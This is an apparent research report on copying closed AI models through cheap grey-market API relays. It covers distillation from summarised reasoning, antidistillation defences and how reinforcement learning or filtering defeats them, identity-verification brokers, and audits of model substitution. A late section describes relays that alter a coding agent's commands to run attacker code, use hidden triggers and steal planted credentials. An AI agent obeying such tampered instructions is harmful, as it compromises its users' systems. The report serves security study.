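| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4 | 13.0 | 27.6 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers | 19.8 | 16.4 | 1.6 | 5.5 |
| A weak open model's own traces | 63.2 | 48.8 | 19.7 | 11.3 |
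| Reconstruction, helper built from the weak model | 73.2 | 48.3 | 31.6 | 16.8 |
| R1's own traces | 72.2 | 59.6 | 43.7 | 23.8 |
| Reconstruction, helper built from R1 | 76.0 | 52.4 | 43.7 | 19.9 |

Summaries were useless as direct training material, but reconstruction made them usable. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that Qwen scored 31.6% in science with the weak helper, against 19.7% when it trained on the weak model's own traces. But Qwen scored 28.3% with no further training, so those traces had made it worse, and the real improvement with the weak helper was 3.3 points. Scores were much higher with the strong helper, but someone with access to R1 could have trained on R1's traces for free and got about the same result for Qwen and a better one for Llama.

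This is not surprising, since R1 is roughly as capable as GPT-5.4 mini. Zhang and colleagues expect reconstruction to help most when the closed model is far ahead of anything the copier already has. Providers worry about that case, and the GPT-5.4 mini experiment doesn't settle how much reconstruction would help there. Increasing the number of queries from 5,000 to 15,000 did help, raising Qwen's maths score from 67.0% to 80.8% and its science score from 38.8% to 44.5%.

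Reinforcement learning strengthens the case against summaries as a defence. Javaheri and colleagues trained a 3-billion-weight Llama model on reconstructed traces. At first it did worse than a copy trained on the full traces, but after reinforcement learning the two did essentially equally well on the harder maths tests. They repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. For Claude and GPT, they could also train on the actual hidden traces, which they had obtained through a separate flaw and reported to the companies. Training on the reconstructed traces again worked about as well as training on the actual ones.

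In these tests the student needed only rough guidance from the teacher, because the second stage of training made up for much of what was missing. But the students were tiny by current standards, and the subject was maths, where a program can check every answer. On a task with no easy way to check answers, the second stage would be harder to carry out and the quality of the traces might matter more. Javaheri and colleagues also chose not to use the providers' most capable models, partly for safety reasons.

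### Learning from an agent's work

Someone who wants to copy a coding agent needs records of whole jobs. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) defines such a record as the agent's standing instructions, a description of the task, and a series of actions, each followed by the computer's output. The student model learns to predict the teacher model's next action from everything before it.

The trainer normally removes bad examples before training. *AgentTune* (2026) describes software that drops records with wrong final answers, badly formed data or citations that the retrieved material does not support. The student trains on the teacher's reasoning, tool calls and answers. Tool outputs stay in the record as context, but the student does not learn to reproduce them.

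Filtering can discard most of the teacher's output. For *Gym-Anything* (2026), researchers had Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, operate ordinary computer programs to produce training data for a student with 2 billion weights. They allowed up to four attempts per task and collected about 2,000 successful records from 10,000 tasks. If every failed task used all four attempts, each usable record took about 17 attempts.

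A student that trains only on fixed records may also struggle once it makes a mistake, because records of the teacher's successes rarely show how to recover from the student's particular errors. *Persistent Teacher Anchoring for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) proposes having the student attempt the task itself while the teacher accepts or corrects each proposed step. But the student also learns to match the teacher's token probabilities, which a closed model's API usually doesn't return. A customer could still collect the corrections as text, but would have to call the teacher at every step.

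A relay's logs would suit the simpler method well, because they contain evidence of which answers worked, and this would help a trainer pick out the successful jobs. The maths experiments don't show how much of an agent's skill a student would gain from those logs. Javaheri and colleagues expect similar methods to work for agents, since an agent's intermediate outputs reveal a lot of information, but they did not test this.

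### What a million answers would cost

Collecting 1 million answers of 5,000 tokens each, for example, would take 5 billion output tokens. At $20 per million tokens, that would cost $100,000. Through a relay charging a tenth of that price, it would cost $10,000.

The $20 price is a round number, and prices vary widely between models. The total would be $250,000 at Claude Fable 5's launch price of $50, and $22,500 at the $4.50 that Zhang and colleagues paid for GPT-5.4 mini. These totals exclude input tokens. They also exclude failed attempts, which could multiply the cost of agent records many times over.

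Zhang and colleagues paid $173.28 for 10,000 queries, or about 1.7 cents each. This included the hidden reasoning, since OpenAI charges for reasoning tokens even when it returns only a summary. A copier who has to reconstruct the reasoning therefore also pays for the original reasoning.

An experiment on this scale doesn't need an account pool, because an ordinary customer might send 10,000 requests in normal work. A pool is more useful for collecting millions of answers, because that volume from one account would attract attention. Even then, using a discounted relay may not save the buyer money. If the relay secretly substitutes a cheaper model, the training set will contain a weaker teacher's answers, and the buyer might find out only after training the student.

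For a company that trains large models, $100,000 is a small sum. The base model and the later reinforcement learning cost more. Javaheri and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as the part of post-training that uses the most computing power. Cheap answers are therefore most useful to a developer that already has a strong model and plenty of hardware. People disagree about how much these answers have helped particular companies, and Toner says public information doesn't settle the question.

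### Making answers worse teachers

A provider might instead try to return answers that help the customer but harm any student model that trains on them. Savani and colleagues proposed a method for this called antidistillation sampling. Since the provider doesn't know which student someone will train, it uses its own small model as a proxy.

The provider first makes a second copy of the proxy and shifts its weights slightly in the direction that makes it worse at, say, maths. If the damaged copy gives a token a higher probability than the original does, then training on that token would tend to push a student in the same bad direction. Let *P*ₜ(*v*) be the original proxy's probability for token *v*, *P*⁻ₜ(*v*) the damaged copy's, and ε the size of the shift. The harm from training on that token is approximately

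Δₜ(*v*) = [log *P*⁻ₜ(*v*) − log *P*ₜ(*v*)] / ε

The teacher then picks each token with a probability proportional to

exp( log *T*ₜ(*v*)/τ + λΔₜ(*v*) )

where τ, the temperature, controls how random the choice is and λ controls the strength of the defence. At λ = 0 the teacher writes normally. As λ rises, it picks harmful tokens more often. Computing Δ takes two extra runs of the proxy for every token, which adds to the cost of each answer.

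Savani and colleagues used a 7-billion-weight teacher, a Qwen proxy and a Llama student, and the defence worked even though the student and proxy came from different model families. They could lower the student's accuracy below its untrained level while the teacher still got 70% of its answers right. When they got the same effect by making the teacher's writing more random, the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%.

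But a customer who pays for a reasoning model would not accept 70% if the undefended model did noticeably better. The sample traces also contain obvious damage. In one, the model repeats the word "fiber", declines to help with a sum about a painter's sales, and then solves it correctly. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports answers in which the reasoning switches to another language although the question was in English. Scoring only the final answer would miss this harm to the user.

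Visible damage also makes the defence easier to defeat. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) notes that a copier could filter out the garbled traces, request new ones, or have a small model flag them. It makes the same criticism of Defensive Output Generation, another method, which retrains the teacher's last layer and can produce reasoning that changes topic abruptly or repeats itself.

Later researchers have tried to keep the text readable. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) targets self-talk in a model's reasoning, which carries little information but is hard for a student model to predict. Ma and colleagues say the method also moves intermediate conclusions ahead of the steps that lead to them. They consider it better at preserving meaning than earlier defences but weak at preventing distillation.

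Their own approach has a second model rewrite each trace, following instructions that the researchers optimised to make students trained on the traces less accurate. It cut students' accuracy by up to 61.3%, to below 20% on two maths tests. Paraphrasing the rewritten traces before training made the students even worse. The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on one test and 22% on the other, because the rewriting model corrected some of its mistakes.

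That last result is less encouraging than it looks. The rewriting model, gpt-oss-120b, was far larger than the 7-billion-weight teacher. A provider defending its best model would have no stronger model to correct its answers, and would have to run a second model on every answer. Ma and colleagues also tested only students trained to copy text, without reinforcement learning afterwards.

Javaheri and colleagues found that this further training can undo antidistillation sampling. They applied the defence at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% in relative terms. All three harmed a half-billion-weight student at first. After reinforcement learning, the students trained on the two milder versions performed almost as well as one trained on normal answers. Only the strongest version had a lasting effect, but it made the teacher so inaccurate that it was hardly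 worth copying. Nobody appears to have run the same test on Ma and colleagues' rewritten traces.

Summaries do less damage to the answers, and Javaheri and colleagues say they keep secrets in the hidden reasoning, such as passwords, from reaching users. But *Hiding in Plain Sight* warns that summaries can introduce false statements or leave out key steps, which makes mistakes harder for users to spot. A provider could also shorten the answers, but a mathematician who asks for a complete proof needs the same steps as someone copying the model. Restricting a narrow class of requests is more practical, as Anthropic does for cybersecurity with Claude Fable 5, although legitimate security researchers then lose that help.

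If prevention fails, a watermark may provide evidence of copying. Ma and colleagues inserted a hidden association between a trigger and a response into 10% of the teacher's traces, then checked whether students had learned it. With five test questions, they detected it in every trial on an 8-billion-weight Llama student and in 55% of trials on a 3-billion-weight one. With twenty questions, they detected it in 99% of trials on the smaller student, and false alarms stayed at 2% or less. The test works only if the provider can question the suspected student and the student trained on text that carries the watermark. Zhang and colleagues say it is an open question whether a watermark would survive if the copier replaced the teacher's reasoning with a reconstruction.

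## Field reports on the resale market for blocked models

Most of what the public knows about the resale trade comes from reporters and researchers who talked to people in it, read the advertisements and tracked the prices. Experiments can measure what a student model learns from a teacher's answers, but they can't identify who is collecting those answers.

Several later accounts build on the investigation that Qian published in ChinaTalk in May 2026. According to her footnotes, she relied on desk research and informal conversations, though she doesn't say how many people she spoke to. Much of her account of pricing comes from public discussions among Chinese developers. She also mentions using Claude herself from mainland China through a connection to Singapore. This kind of research can show how a trade is organised and what its members say about it, but not how many sellers use each trick.

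### The supply chain

The chain that Qian describes starts with merchants who register or buy accounts in bulk. They rely on services that rent out foreign phone numbers for sign-up codes, sellers of payment cards that work abroad, and programmers who study Anthropic's software for changes in how it detects abuse. The relays try to rotate these accounts before Anthropic flags them. Their customers are developers, companies that use the models for internal work, app makers, and smaller resellers who buy access wholesale and resell it on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site.

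Hardly anyone runs the whole chain, so when Anthropic shuts down one relay, the account merchants and customers remain, and Qian says a replacement can be running within hours. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a platform that gave life scientists in blocked countries access to Claude. Anthropic banned all the associated accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days.

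In April 2026, the White House described networks of proxy accounts as a tool that Chinese AI developers used for distillation. Qian argues that this misreads a much larger market, whose customers include professors, students, hobbyists and programmers at ordinary companies. She doesn't count these customers, but relays do business in ways that support her argument. Community pages rank the relays by price and reliability, and customers pay through WeChat or Alipay, none of which would be needed to serve only a few AI labs.

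### How access can cost a tenth of the official price

Relays usually charge 1 yuan for what Anthropic sells for a dollar, according to Qian. A yuan is worth about 15 US cents, so the discount is about 85%. She puts discounts at 70% to 90% and says some sellers charge as little as 5% of the official price.

Free credit is the best-documented explanation for the low prices, because one seller advertised it. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) covers an analysis of the reseller Poison Claude by the identity-security company Okta. On its website, the reseller told customers that it pooled accounts holding free credits, such as the $100 that AWS gives to new users of Bedrock, and charged 5% to 15% of the official price. A configuration error exposed that it had 881 users. If the website was accurate about using Bedrock, the requests sent through it ran on AWS's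 servers, where Anthropic can't read them.

Free credit worth $100 brings in $10 when resold at a tenth of the official price. Qian says merchants collect Anthropic's credit for new API accounts in bulk, but that credit is $5 per account and would bring in 50 cents. Reselling it is worthwhile only if opening an account costs almost nothing.

Shared subscriptions could support a bigger business. Suppose a relay pays $200 for a month of Claude Max and resells the allowance at 15% of the API price. It breaks even once its customers have used tokens with an official price of about $1,330, and any further sales are profit. The plan may not allow that much use, since Anthropic sets the usage limits and can change them. Qian also lists unused allowances bought from other people and discounts meant for companies or universities, but she gives no figures for either.

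The evidence on theft is patchier. Willison (2026), a software developer summarising an investigation by Matt Lenhard, mentions stolen cards and chargebacks, in which a buyer uses the service and then gets the card company to reverse the payment. Some resellers also send requests through companies' unprotected customer-support chatbots, so that those companies pay for the tokens. Anthropic says that relays use stolen cards and stolen API keys, and it can see failed payments and complaints from the keys' owners. IBTimes UK's *Turns Out There's a Huge Black Market for Claude AI Tokens* notes that forum users also accused relays of payment fraud but offered no evidence of how common it was.

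Some relays also save money by substituting cheaper models, which researchers have confirmed by testing the answers. A low price per token can also mislead customers because moving them between accounts often breaks the cache, so they pay full price again for text that the provider would otherwise have reused cheaply. Qian says that some of these cache breaks are a side effect of avoiding bans, that others may be deliberate, and that outsiders can hardly tell which.

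### Whether relays sell their logs

Qian argues that these savings can't fully explain the lowest prices, and that income from logs makes up the difference. Several Chinese developers regard the logs as the real source of profit. But Poison Claude attributed prices of 5% to 15% to free credits alone. Its explanation may be incomplete, since a seller is unlikely to advertise that it also sells customers' conversations. Still, a very low price is not good evidence that a relay sells logs.

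Relay logs are useful for training models. For example, if a developer asks a coding agent to fix a payment system that fails a test, the log would contain the relevant files, the agent's first attempt, the new error message, the developer's correction and the version that finally passed. To produce the same record artificially, a trainer would have to invent the software and the fault, pay for the failed attempts and find a way to check the result, all of which the relay's customer already does.

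The logs also have weaknesses as training data. Claude normally returns only a summary of its reasoning, so most logs would lack the full reasoning traces that helped student models most in experiments. A buyer also has to trust the relay's operator about which model wrote the answers. An operator that secretly substitutes cheaper models knows which records are genuine, but has an incentive to sell the others as Claude's.

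Qian cautions that systematic log sales remain unverified, but later in the article she says that customers' data "demonstrably enters downstream markets" for training, data brokerage or fraud. She documents no sale, so the first statement is safer. IBTimes UK repeated her caveat, while *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, a newsletter article, states as fact that relays sell their logs.

The most concrete evidence in Qian's article is a group of datasets on Hugging Face, a site where people share models and training data. The datasets contain reasoning outputs attributed to Claude Opus 4.6, with no clear source. They show that people collect such material and give it away, but not that it came from a relay, that anyone paid for it, or that anyone trained a commercial model on it. Anyone with an ordinary account could generate thousands of answers for a few hundred dollars. The prompts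 might help identify the source. Textbook problems in a uniform style would suggest that one person generated the set, while private file names and half-finished work from many different companies would suggest that it came from a log of users' requests.

Anthropic gave stronger evidence in September 2026, when it said that Chinese labs had bought transcripts from resellers, including relay operators who saved conversations without users' knowledge or consent. 안 (2026), in *[안광섭 AI 진테제] 중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매*, a column for ZDNet Korea, treats this as the proof that Qian lacked in May. According to the column, Anthropic said that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought conversations from an outside data vendor and used them for distillation. 안 discloses a business tie to MiniMax, which Anthropic also accused in the same report.

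Anthropic's claim is not proof. Anthropic can see the requests that reach its own service but not a sale between two other companies, so it must have learned of the sale from other evidence or inferred it. It also competes with the companies it accuses and wants governments to act against them. Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry has rejected the wider distillation accusations by US officials as having no basis in fact or law. Still, Anthropic's claim is specific enough to be proved wrong, and it fits what Chinese developers had been saying. It is now reasonable to think that some relays have sold logs, but it is unknown how many do so or whether the sales pay for the discounts.

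### Resellers in Beijing and shell companies abroad

In October 2026, The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* described an ordinary office building in Haidian, a district of Beijing full of universities and technology companies. According to one occupant, six of the building's roughly 30 tenants were selling access to Claude and other American models.

When 안 and DT Next retold the story, they gave the count but left out the occupant. The estimate of the national total also changed. 안 reports between several thousand and tens of thousands of resellers, while DT Next reports tens of thousands.

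안 also says some resellers started by registering accounts with large collections of email addresses and identity details they already had from earlier cryptocurrency or online-shopping businesses. They pay with cards loaded from USDT, a digital currency tied to the dollar.

DT Next reports that some resellers sign enterprise agreements through shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States. A relay's traffic would look less strange coming from a shell company than from hundreds of disposable accounts, because providers expect a business customer to send a lot of requests from many employees. The contract also makes it harder to tell a reseller from a genuine foreign firm, because most of the evidence about the real customers is in China.

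But shell companies that buy access as enterprise customers are billed for it. They may negotiate a discount, but are unlikely to get 90% off, so they don't explain the cheapest tokens unless they never pay their bills. They probably supply resellers whose customers will pay more for reliability. This is an inference from the prices, and the published summaries don't include what these resellers charge.

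Some large Chinese companies have apparently not needed a reseller. OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude* reports claims from unnamed people that the financial company Ant gave employees corporate Claude accounts through an internal network connected to its Singapore business. This differs from the shell-company trade because Ant's Singapore business is real and the accounts were for its own staff. Anthropic had already acknowledged in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that companies from blocked countries were using foreign subsidiaries to get access. A crackdown on such arrangements could lead some of those employees to use relays.

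### Paid sign-ups in Indonesia

Since April 2026, Anthropic has asked some users for a photo ID and a live selfie. In countries where Claude is available, account sellers have responded by paying people to complete this check for someone else. Francis Cheng, a technology journalist in Hong Kong, investigated this trade in Indonesia for ChinaTalk in December 2026.

A 24-year-old woman whom Cheng calls Victoria answered an offer on X. The brokers added her to a group chat, gave her an email address and a payment card, and had her open a Claude account and buy a subscription. She earned 16,000 rupiah (about a dollar), which she estimated was 3% of her monthly income. Azwa, a university student, first did the work herself and then recruited about 20 others. For each completed job, the recruit earned 30,000 rupiah and Azwa earned 20,000. Neither woman knew who would use the accounts.

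A seller who calls himself OnChain Chris posted a video about riding 1,500 kilometres by motorcycle to collect accounts from Indonesian villagers. Cheng matched one shot to a river bend in East Java and traced a colleague's photograph to a restaurant on Sumatra, so the sellers probably made the journey. Other pictures show village women sitting with phones beside men holding a whiteboard. HK01's *Claude實名驗證催生灰色產業 帳號商疑赴印尼農村找大媽刷臉註冊* reports that, according to the Indonesian publications Tirto and Siberaman, the pictures do not prove that any deal was completed. The advertisement also included a promise to help China's own AI models, but HK01 found no evidence connecting it to the labs that Anthropic has accused.

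The advertised prices show how little of the money reaches the people whose identities make the sale possible:

| Item | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to the person who opens the account | 16,000–30,000 rupiah (about $1–2) | Workers interviewed by Cheng |
| Recruiter's commission | 20,000 rupiah (a little over $1) | Azwa, interviewed by Cheng |
| Identity check, sold to the customer | From 65 yuan (about $10); $20 at another shop | Online listings reported by Cheng |
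| Claude Max account, ready to use | 1,300 yuan (about $195) | Forum listing reported by HK01 |

The gap between the first and third rows is not all profit, because the seller also pays for cards, recruiters and failed attempts. Cheng did not trace any one account from an Indonesian worker to a Chinese buyer.

The lasting danger for the workers is that someone could misuse their documents and images of their faces. Qian warns that criminals could use these to open bank accounts or make deepfakes, leaving the worker to deal with the police or the debt. She gives no case in which this happened to someone who had verified a Claude account. Renting out an account carries a more immediate risk, because a stranger's requests appear under the worker's name. It is hard to call the workers' consent informed, given that people in informal work often don't ask who is paying them, especially when the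 amount is small, according to Bagong Suyanto, an Indonesian sociologist whom Cheng interviewed.

The cryptocurrency trade was paying people to verify accounts before the brokers did it for Claude. Cheng found Indonesian Facebook posts from 2024 that offered 25,000 to 30,000 rupiah to verify an account at Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. One member of the motorcycle team said that people in the same village had been doing Bybit checks the year before. Maoli, a broker who used to arrange checks for cryptocurrency customers, told Cheng that mostly the same people abroad now did them for Claude. Individual customers bring him one or two accounts to verify, and operators of relays and account pools bring him whole batches. What he described is the clearest evidence linking the paid sign-ups to the relays.

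A similar trade seems to exist in Russia, where Claude is also unavailable. Life.ru's *В России появился теневой бизнес на подтверждении аккаунтов Claude* repeats a report from a Telegram news channel that brokers charge 4,000 to 5,000 roubles for an account verification check and recruit Tajik, Kyrgyz and Uzbek workers, some of them on building sites.

### Why people buy, and what they risk

Engineers and academics in China told WIRED that they preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code, according to *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions*. People in China can usually reach ChatGPT with a disguised connection, a foreign phone number and a foreign payment method. Anthropic closes accounts more often than OpenAI does, even when users take these precautions. A relay can move its customers to another account after a ban, while someone who bought a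 single account has to start again.

Xiaopai Liu, who runs an AI image generator with four employees, told Cheng that he judged models by how many of his problems they couldn't solve each week, which was about five for an OpenAI model and one for Claude. He needed six or seven Max accounts to get through his work, and he has lost nearly 20 accounts to bans. For a small company with millions of users, the extra accounts were cheaper than hiring another programmer.

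The large discounts apply mainly to tokens bought through relays, and a resold account can cost nearly as much as an official one. Macheng Shen, an independent AI researcher, paid a reseller 1,250 yuan (about $190) for a Max account that officially costs $200, after Anthropic had banned two of his accounts.

Shen never got into Claude, because someone had already changed the password of the Google account that came with his purchase. The seller offered a refund after Shen complained publicly, but he had not received it when Cheng's article appeared. Other sellers are more open about their terms. The forum listing that HK01 found guaranteed only the first login. A reader's comment on ChinaTalk describes people who paid around $100 and lost both the money and the account, with nobody to appeal to.

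Experienced buyers know about these risks. Chinese developers use the slang word "dumbed-down" when a relay's answers become suspiciously poor. They also warn one another that an operator could use private prompts for fraud or blackmail. Some have built their own relays and published instructions so that others can avoid the commercial ones. Okta suggests that some customers also want privacy, although a relay hides them from the provider but not from its own operator.

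Other people run the same risks without choosing to. Qian reports that some of the relays' customers build the connection into their own apps, and the users of those apps may not know that their text passes through a grey-market server. A programmer who pastes an employer's code into a relay likewise takes a risk on the employer's behalf.

Demand could fall if other models catch up. Qian told WIRED that Chinese models were six to nine months behind American ones and that the gap was obvious in programming. Liu began to reconsider Claude after a customer complained in November 2026 that his paid account had switched to the free plan. Liu said that Claude could not find the cause, while a new Gemini model from Google attributed it to the customer's own attempt to attack the platform. Liu bought three Gemini accounts and said that if he lost another Claude account, he might not replace it.

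### Volumes and final buyers

None of these reports shows how large the market is. Siberaman counted 28 offers of identity checks from 16 online sellers on one day in November, but that doesn't show how many were sold, and the same supplier may be behind several shops. The Hacker News gives user counts for two resellers, 881 and nearly 970. Multiplying figures like these by the estimated number of resellers would give anywhere from a few million to tens of millions of customers. It would also count many people several times, since resellers buy from one another and customers change relays when one fails.

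Even a reliable customer count would be a poor measure of how much text passes through the relays, because one agent working all day may use more tokens than hundreds of people asking occasional questions. Qian mentions that Singapore had the highest use of Claude per person in the world in April 2026. Chinese users connecting through Singapore may be part of the reason, but Singapore is also a rich city with a large technology industry, and the figure doesn't separate their use from local use.

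Interviews are even less useful for identifying the final buyers, because hardly anyone in the chain knows about anyone beyond the next person. Azwa knew the people she recruited but not the business that paid her. Maoli knows that relay operators bring him accounts to verify, but presumably not whose requests later go through those accounts. An operator can read the requests, but if they come from another reseller, it can't easily tell who wrote them. An operator that sold its logs to a data vendor might likewise never learn whether the next buyer was an AI lab, an advertiser or a criminal. Payment records and the relays' databases could identify some of these buyers, but the people who hold this data have good reason to keep it private.

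## Measurements of resellers from outside: answer tests, network scans and payments

Researchers can study a relay without talking to its operator by buying access and testing the answers, scanning the internet for relay software, or following cryptocurrency payments on public ledgers. These methods produce numbers that interviews can't, but researchers still have to infer where the relay sends requests, what it stores and who buys from it.

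### How to recognise a model from its answers

Because a relay can change the model name in a response, researchers look for differences in the answers themselves, in three main ways.

One is fingerprinting. The researcher sends a fixed set of questions to many known models and turns each model's answers into a list of numbers. The relay's answers to the same questions become another list, and the researcher looks for the known model whose list is closest. For two lists *x* and *y*, the distance is

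*D* = √Σᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

One of the known models will always be the closest, even if the relay's model is not in the collection, so a researcher should doubt a match when the distance is large.

An equality test compares a sample of the relay's answers with official answers to the same prompts, without identifying the relay's model. It reports a difference if a gap that large would occur less than 5% of the time between two samples from the same model. The simplest method is a quiz of questions that the advertised model gets right and cheaper models get wrong.

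*Real Money, Fake Models*, by Zhang and colleagues at Germany's CISPA research centre, measured how often fingerprinting and the equality test err. The researchers built three honest services and three that secretly used another model. Fingerprinting wrongly flagged an honest service 3% of the time and missed a substitution 5% of the time. For the equality test, the rates were 4.7% and 18.7%. Both methods may err more often on real relays, which could use an unlisted model or add their own instructions to each request.

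### Three relays in late 2025

Zhang and colleagues looked for relays in the code that academics publish with their papers. They began with 2,113 papers from two 2024 conferences and found 92 projects that used language models through an API. Of these, 21 used at least one shadow API. They then searched GitHub for the web addresses of those shadow APIs, repeated the search with every new address, and found 17 services used in 187 papers.

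The researchers found 17 services and tested three of them, called A, E and H, which they chose for popularity, accessibility and range of models. Each sold the same eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, which made 24 combinations of service and model. None of the eight was a Claude model. The tests ran between September and December 2025, and four of the 17 services had closed by the time the researchers finished writing.

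Accuracy dropped most on MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam. Google's official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82%, while the versions sold by the relays averaged about 37%. On a test of legal reasoning, the relays' versions scored 40 to 43 points below the official one.

The fingerprints of all three relays matched Gemini 2.5 Flash, which suggests that they hadn't substituted a cheaper model. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the relays used the real model with its reasoning reduced or switched off to save money. Each relay agreed with Google's answers about 49.6% of the time, so their poor results probably had a common cause. They may have bought from the same supplier, or their software may have cut off long answers in the same way, but the scores aren't enough to determine the cause.

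The relays did much better on maths and science, where E averaged 2.64 points below the official models, H 6.46 and A 9.81. But some gaps were much larger. On the AIME 2025 maths competition, A's version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40 points below Google's. The equality test found no significant difference between these two versions on that competition, so passing the test is weak evidence that a relay is delivering the full model.

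Fingerprinting matched 11 of the 24 combinations (45.83%) to the wrong model. Another three matched the right model, but at more than 1.25 times the official version's distance. A false-alarm rate of 3% would produce fewer than one wrong match in 24, so chance does not explain the result. But the 11 cases are very different from one another:

| What the answers resembled | Cases | Model sold, relay and closest match |
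|---|---|---|
| A small open-weight model | 4 | GPT-5 from A and from E (GLM-4-9B); GPT-4o-mini from H (Qwen2.5-7B); DeepSeek-Chat from H (Gemma 2 9B) |
| The same company's non-reasoning model | 2 | DeepSeek-Reasoner from A and from H (DeepSeek-Chat) |
| An older version | 1 | DeepSeek-Chat from A (DeepSeek-V3-0324) |
| A newer or larger model from the same company | 4 | GPT-4o-mini from A (GPT-4o); GPT-5-mini from H (GPT-5); Gemini 2.0 Flash from A and from E (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

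A dishonest relay would not normally do what the last row shows. Some of these cases may be confusion between closely related models. Others may be genuine substitutions, since A charged about seven times Google's price for Gemini 2.0 Flash and could have used the newer model without losing money.

The GPT-5 matches are also doubtful. A's and E's versions scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on AIME. When the researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B directly, it got 3.33% on the same problems. GLM-4-9B is only slightly larger, so it could hardly come so close to GPT-5. The distances were also large, at 20.88 and 23.50, compared with 13.14 for the official GPT-5. A and E were probably running a strong model missing from the collection, or GPT-5 with altered instructions or settings.

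The evidence against H's GPT-4o-mini is stronger. Its answers resembled those of Qwen2.5-7B, it failed the equality test on both maths and science, and its accuracy on AIME fell sharply. H charged 9% more for it than OpenAI did.

Relays can also distort safety research. With one method of disguising harmful requests, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness, while the relays' versions scored 0.67 or 0.68. A researcher who relied on one of these relays would have reported that Google's model was safer than it was.

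### Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra through 20 relays

Wu and colleagues tested two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's flagship GPT-6 Astra, at 20 relays, some of which sold only one of the two. To be included, most of the relays had to offer an English interface and accept a card or PayPal, which excludes much of the Chinese market. Ten of the 20 relays charged less than the official price.

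The researchers used a quiz of 25 questions for each model and asked every question five times. To measure how much substitution the quiz could detect, they mixed official answers with answers from cheaper models. When Claude Haiku 4.5 supplied 10% of the answers in place of Opus, the quiz detected the substitution in 94% of simulations. It was much worse at detecting GPT-6 Luna in place of Astra. When Luna supplied a quarter of the answers, the quiz detected it in only 4% of simulations, rising to 78% when Luna supplied half. The real detection rates are probably lower, because the researchers chose the questions using answers from the same cheaper models.

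Seven of the ten cheap relays differed from the official service on at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. If price made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 7% of the time. Price did not predict accuracy in the CISPA audit either, so paying more is not much protection. Two of the cheap relays answered only about 41% of the Opus questions correctly, compared with at least 99% for the official model.

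When Wu and colleagues repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, six relays differed from the official service in both rounds. One relay matched the official Astra in the first round, so a customer who tested it only then would have thought it reliable, but it was 25 points worse in the second. When asked the same question several times, it sometimes answered correctly and sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded. The most likely explanation is that the relay was sending some requests to an older model.

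Hidden instructions could explain some of the other differences. For one Astra question, OpenAI's API counted 36 input tokens, while three relays reported about 4,417 and a fourth had almost the same surplus. Wu and colleagues say this fits a long set of added instructions, although a relay could also have inflated the count. If the extra tokens were real, they may have been a coding agent's fixed instructions, which can be that long. A model given such instructions may well answer general-knowledge questions differently.

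Customers may pay for the extra text whether or not it exists. The researchers could compare a large surplus with the account balance at only one relay, and that relay had charged for the surplus at the listed price.

### What substitution does to the logs

If a relay substitutes models, its logs contain answers from a weaker teacher model, and this would be harder to detect in a log than in a live relay. Fingerprints and quizzes need particular questions, but a log contains only what customers asked. A buyer with access to the official model could send it some of the logged prompts and run an equality test on the answers. However, the CISPA group's equality test missed almost a fifth of substitutions under controlled conditions, where each dishonest service replaced every answer. Substitution would be even harder to detect in a log where only some of the answers had been replaced.

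The log loses more or less value depending on what the relay substituted. Answers from an open-weight model are worth very little, since the buyer could run that model directly. Answers from Haiku, sold as Opus, still come from a closed model and may teach a weak student model something. If the relay used the real model with reduced reasoning, the answers are genuine but probably contain more mistakes.

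Model substitution makes a relay a worse source of stolen capabilities, but its customers' private data is just as exposed. The logs still contain developers' real code, passwords and corrections, which are valuable whichever model answered.

### Relays that read or change the traffic

Liu and colleagues looked for direct signs of tampering by 428 intermediaries. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) reports that they ran a coding agent through every service on an isolated computer, carried out every command that came back, and watched for unexpected files, programs and network connections. They counted a service as malicious only if it had changed a command so that the agent would run an attacker's code or install an attacker's package.

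One of the nine that did so was among the 28 paid services, and the other eight were among the 400 free ones. Two of the free services hid their behaviour. One began only after 50 requests, and the other acted only on certain projects in which the agent could run commands without asking the user. A short trial would have missed both, and the researchers may have missed others whose triggers they never set off.

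The planted passwords are the best outside evidence that someone reads the traffic. The researchers' own Amazon credentials were used after passing through 17 of the free services, and someone emptied a cryptocurrency wallet controlled by another planted secret. But this test only detects people who use the secrets they find, so it would miss an operator who only keeps or sells copies of the conversations.

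China's Ministry of State Security has warned developers about this risk. The warning covered privacy breaches and illicit trading in data, according to *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026). None of the tampering experiments can confirm that this trading happens.

Wu and colleagues also looked for malicious additions and confirmed none in 3,332 responses. This does not contradict the earlier study, in which 2.1% of 428 services tampered with commands. At that rate, there is about a 65% chance of finding none among 20 services. Wu and colleagues' requests also contained no passwords and ran no commands, which gave an attacker less reason to act. Four relays did return requests to use a tool although the customer had switched tools off. There were 30 such requests, all naming a harmless placeholder. Of these, 24 came from a single relay, and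 none appeared in the second round.

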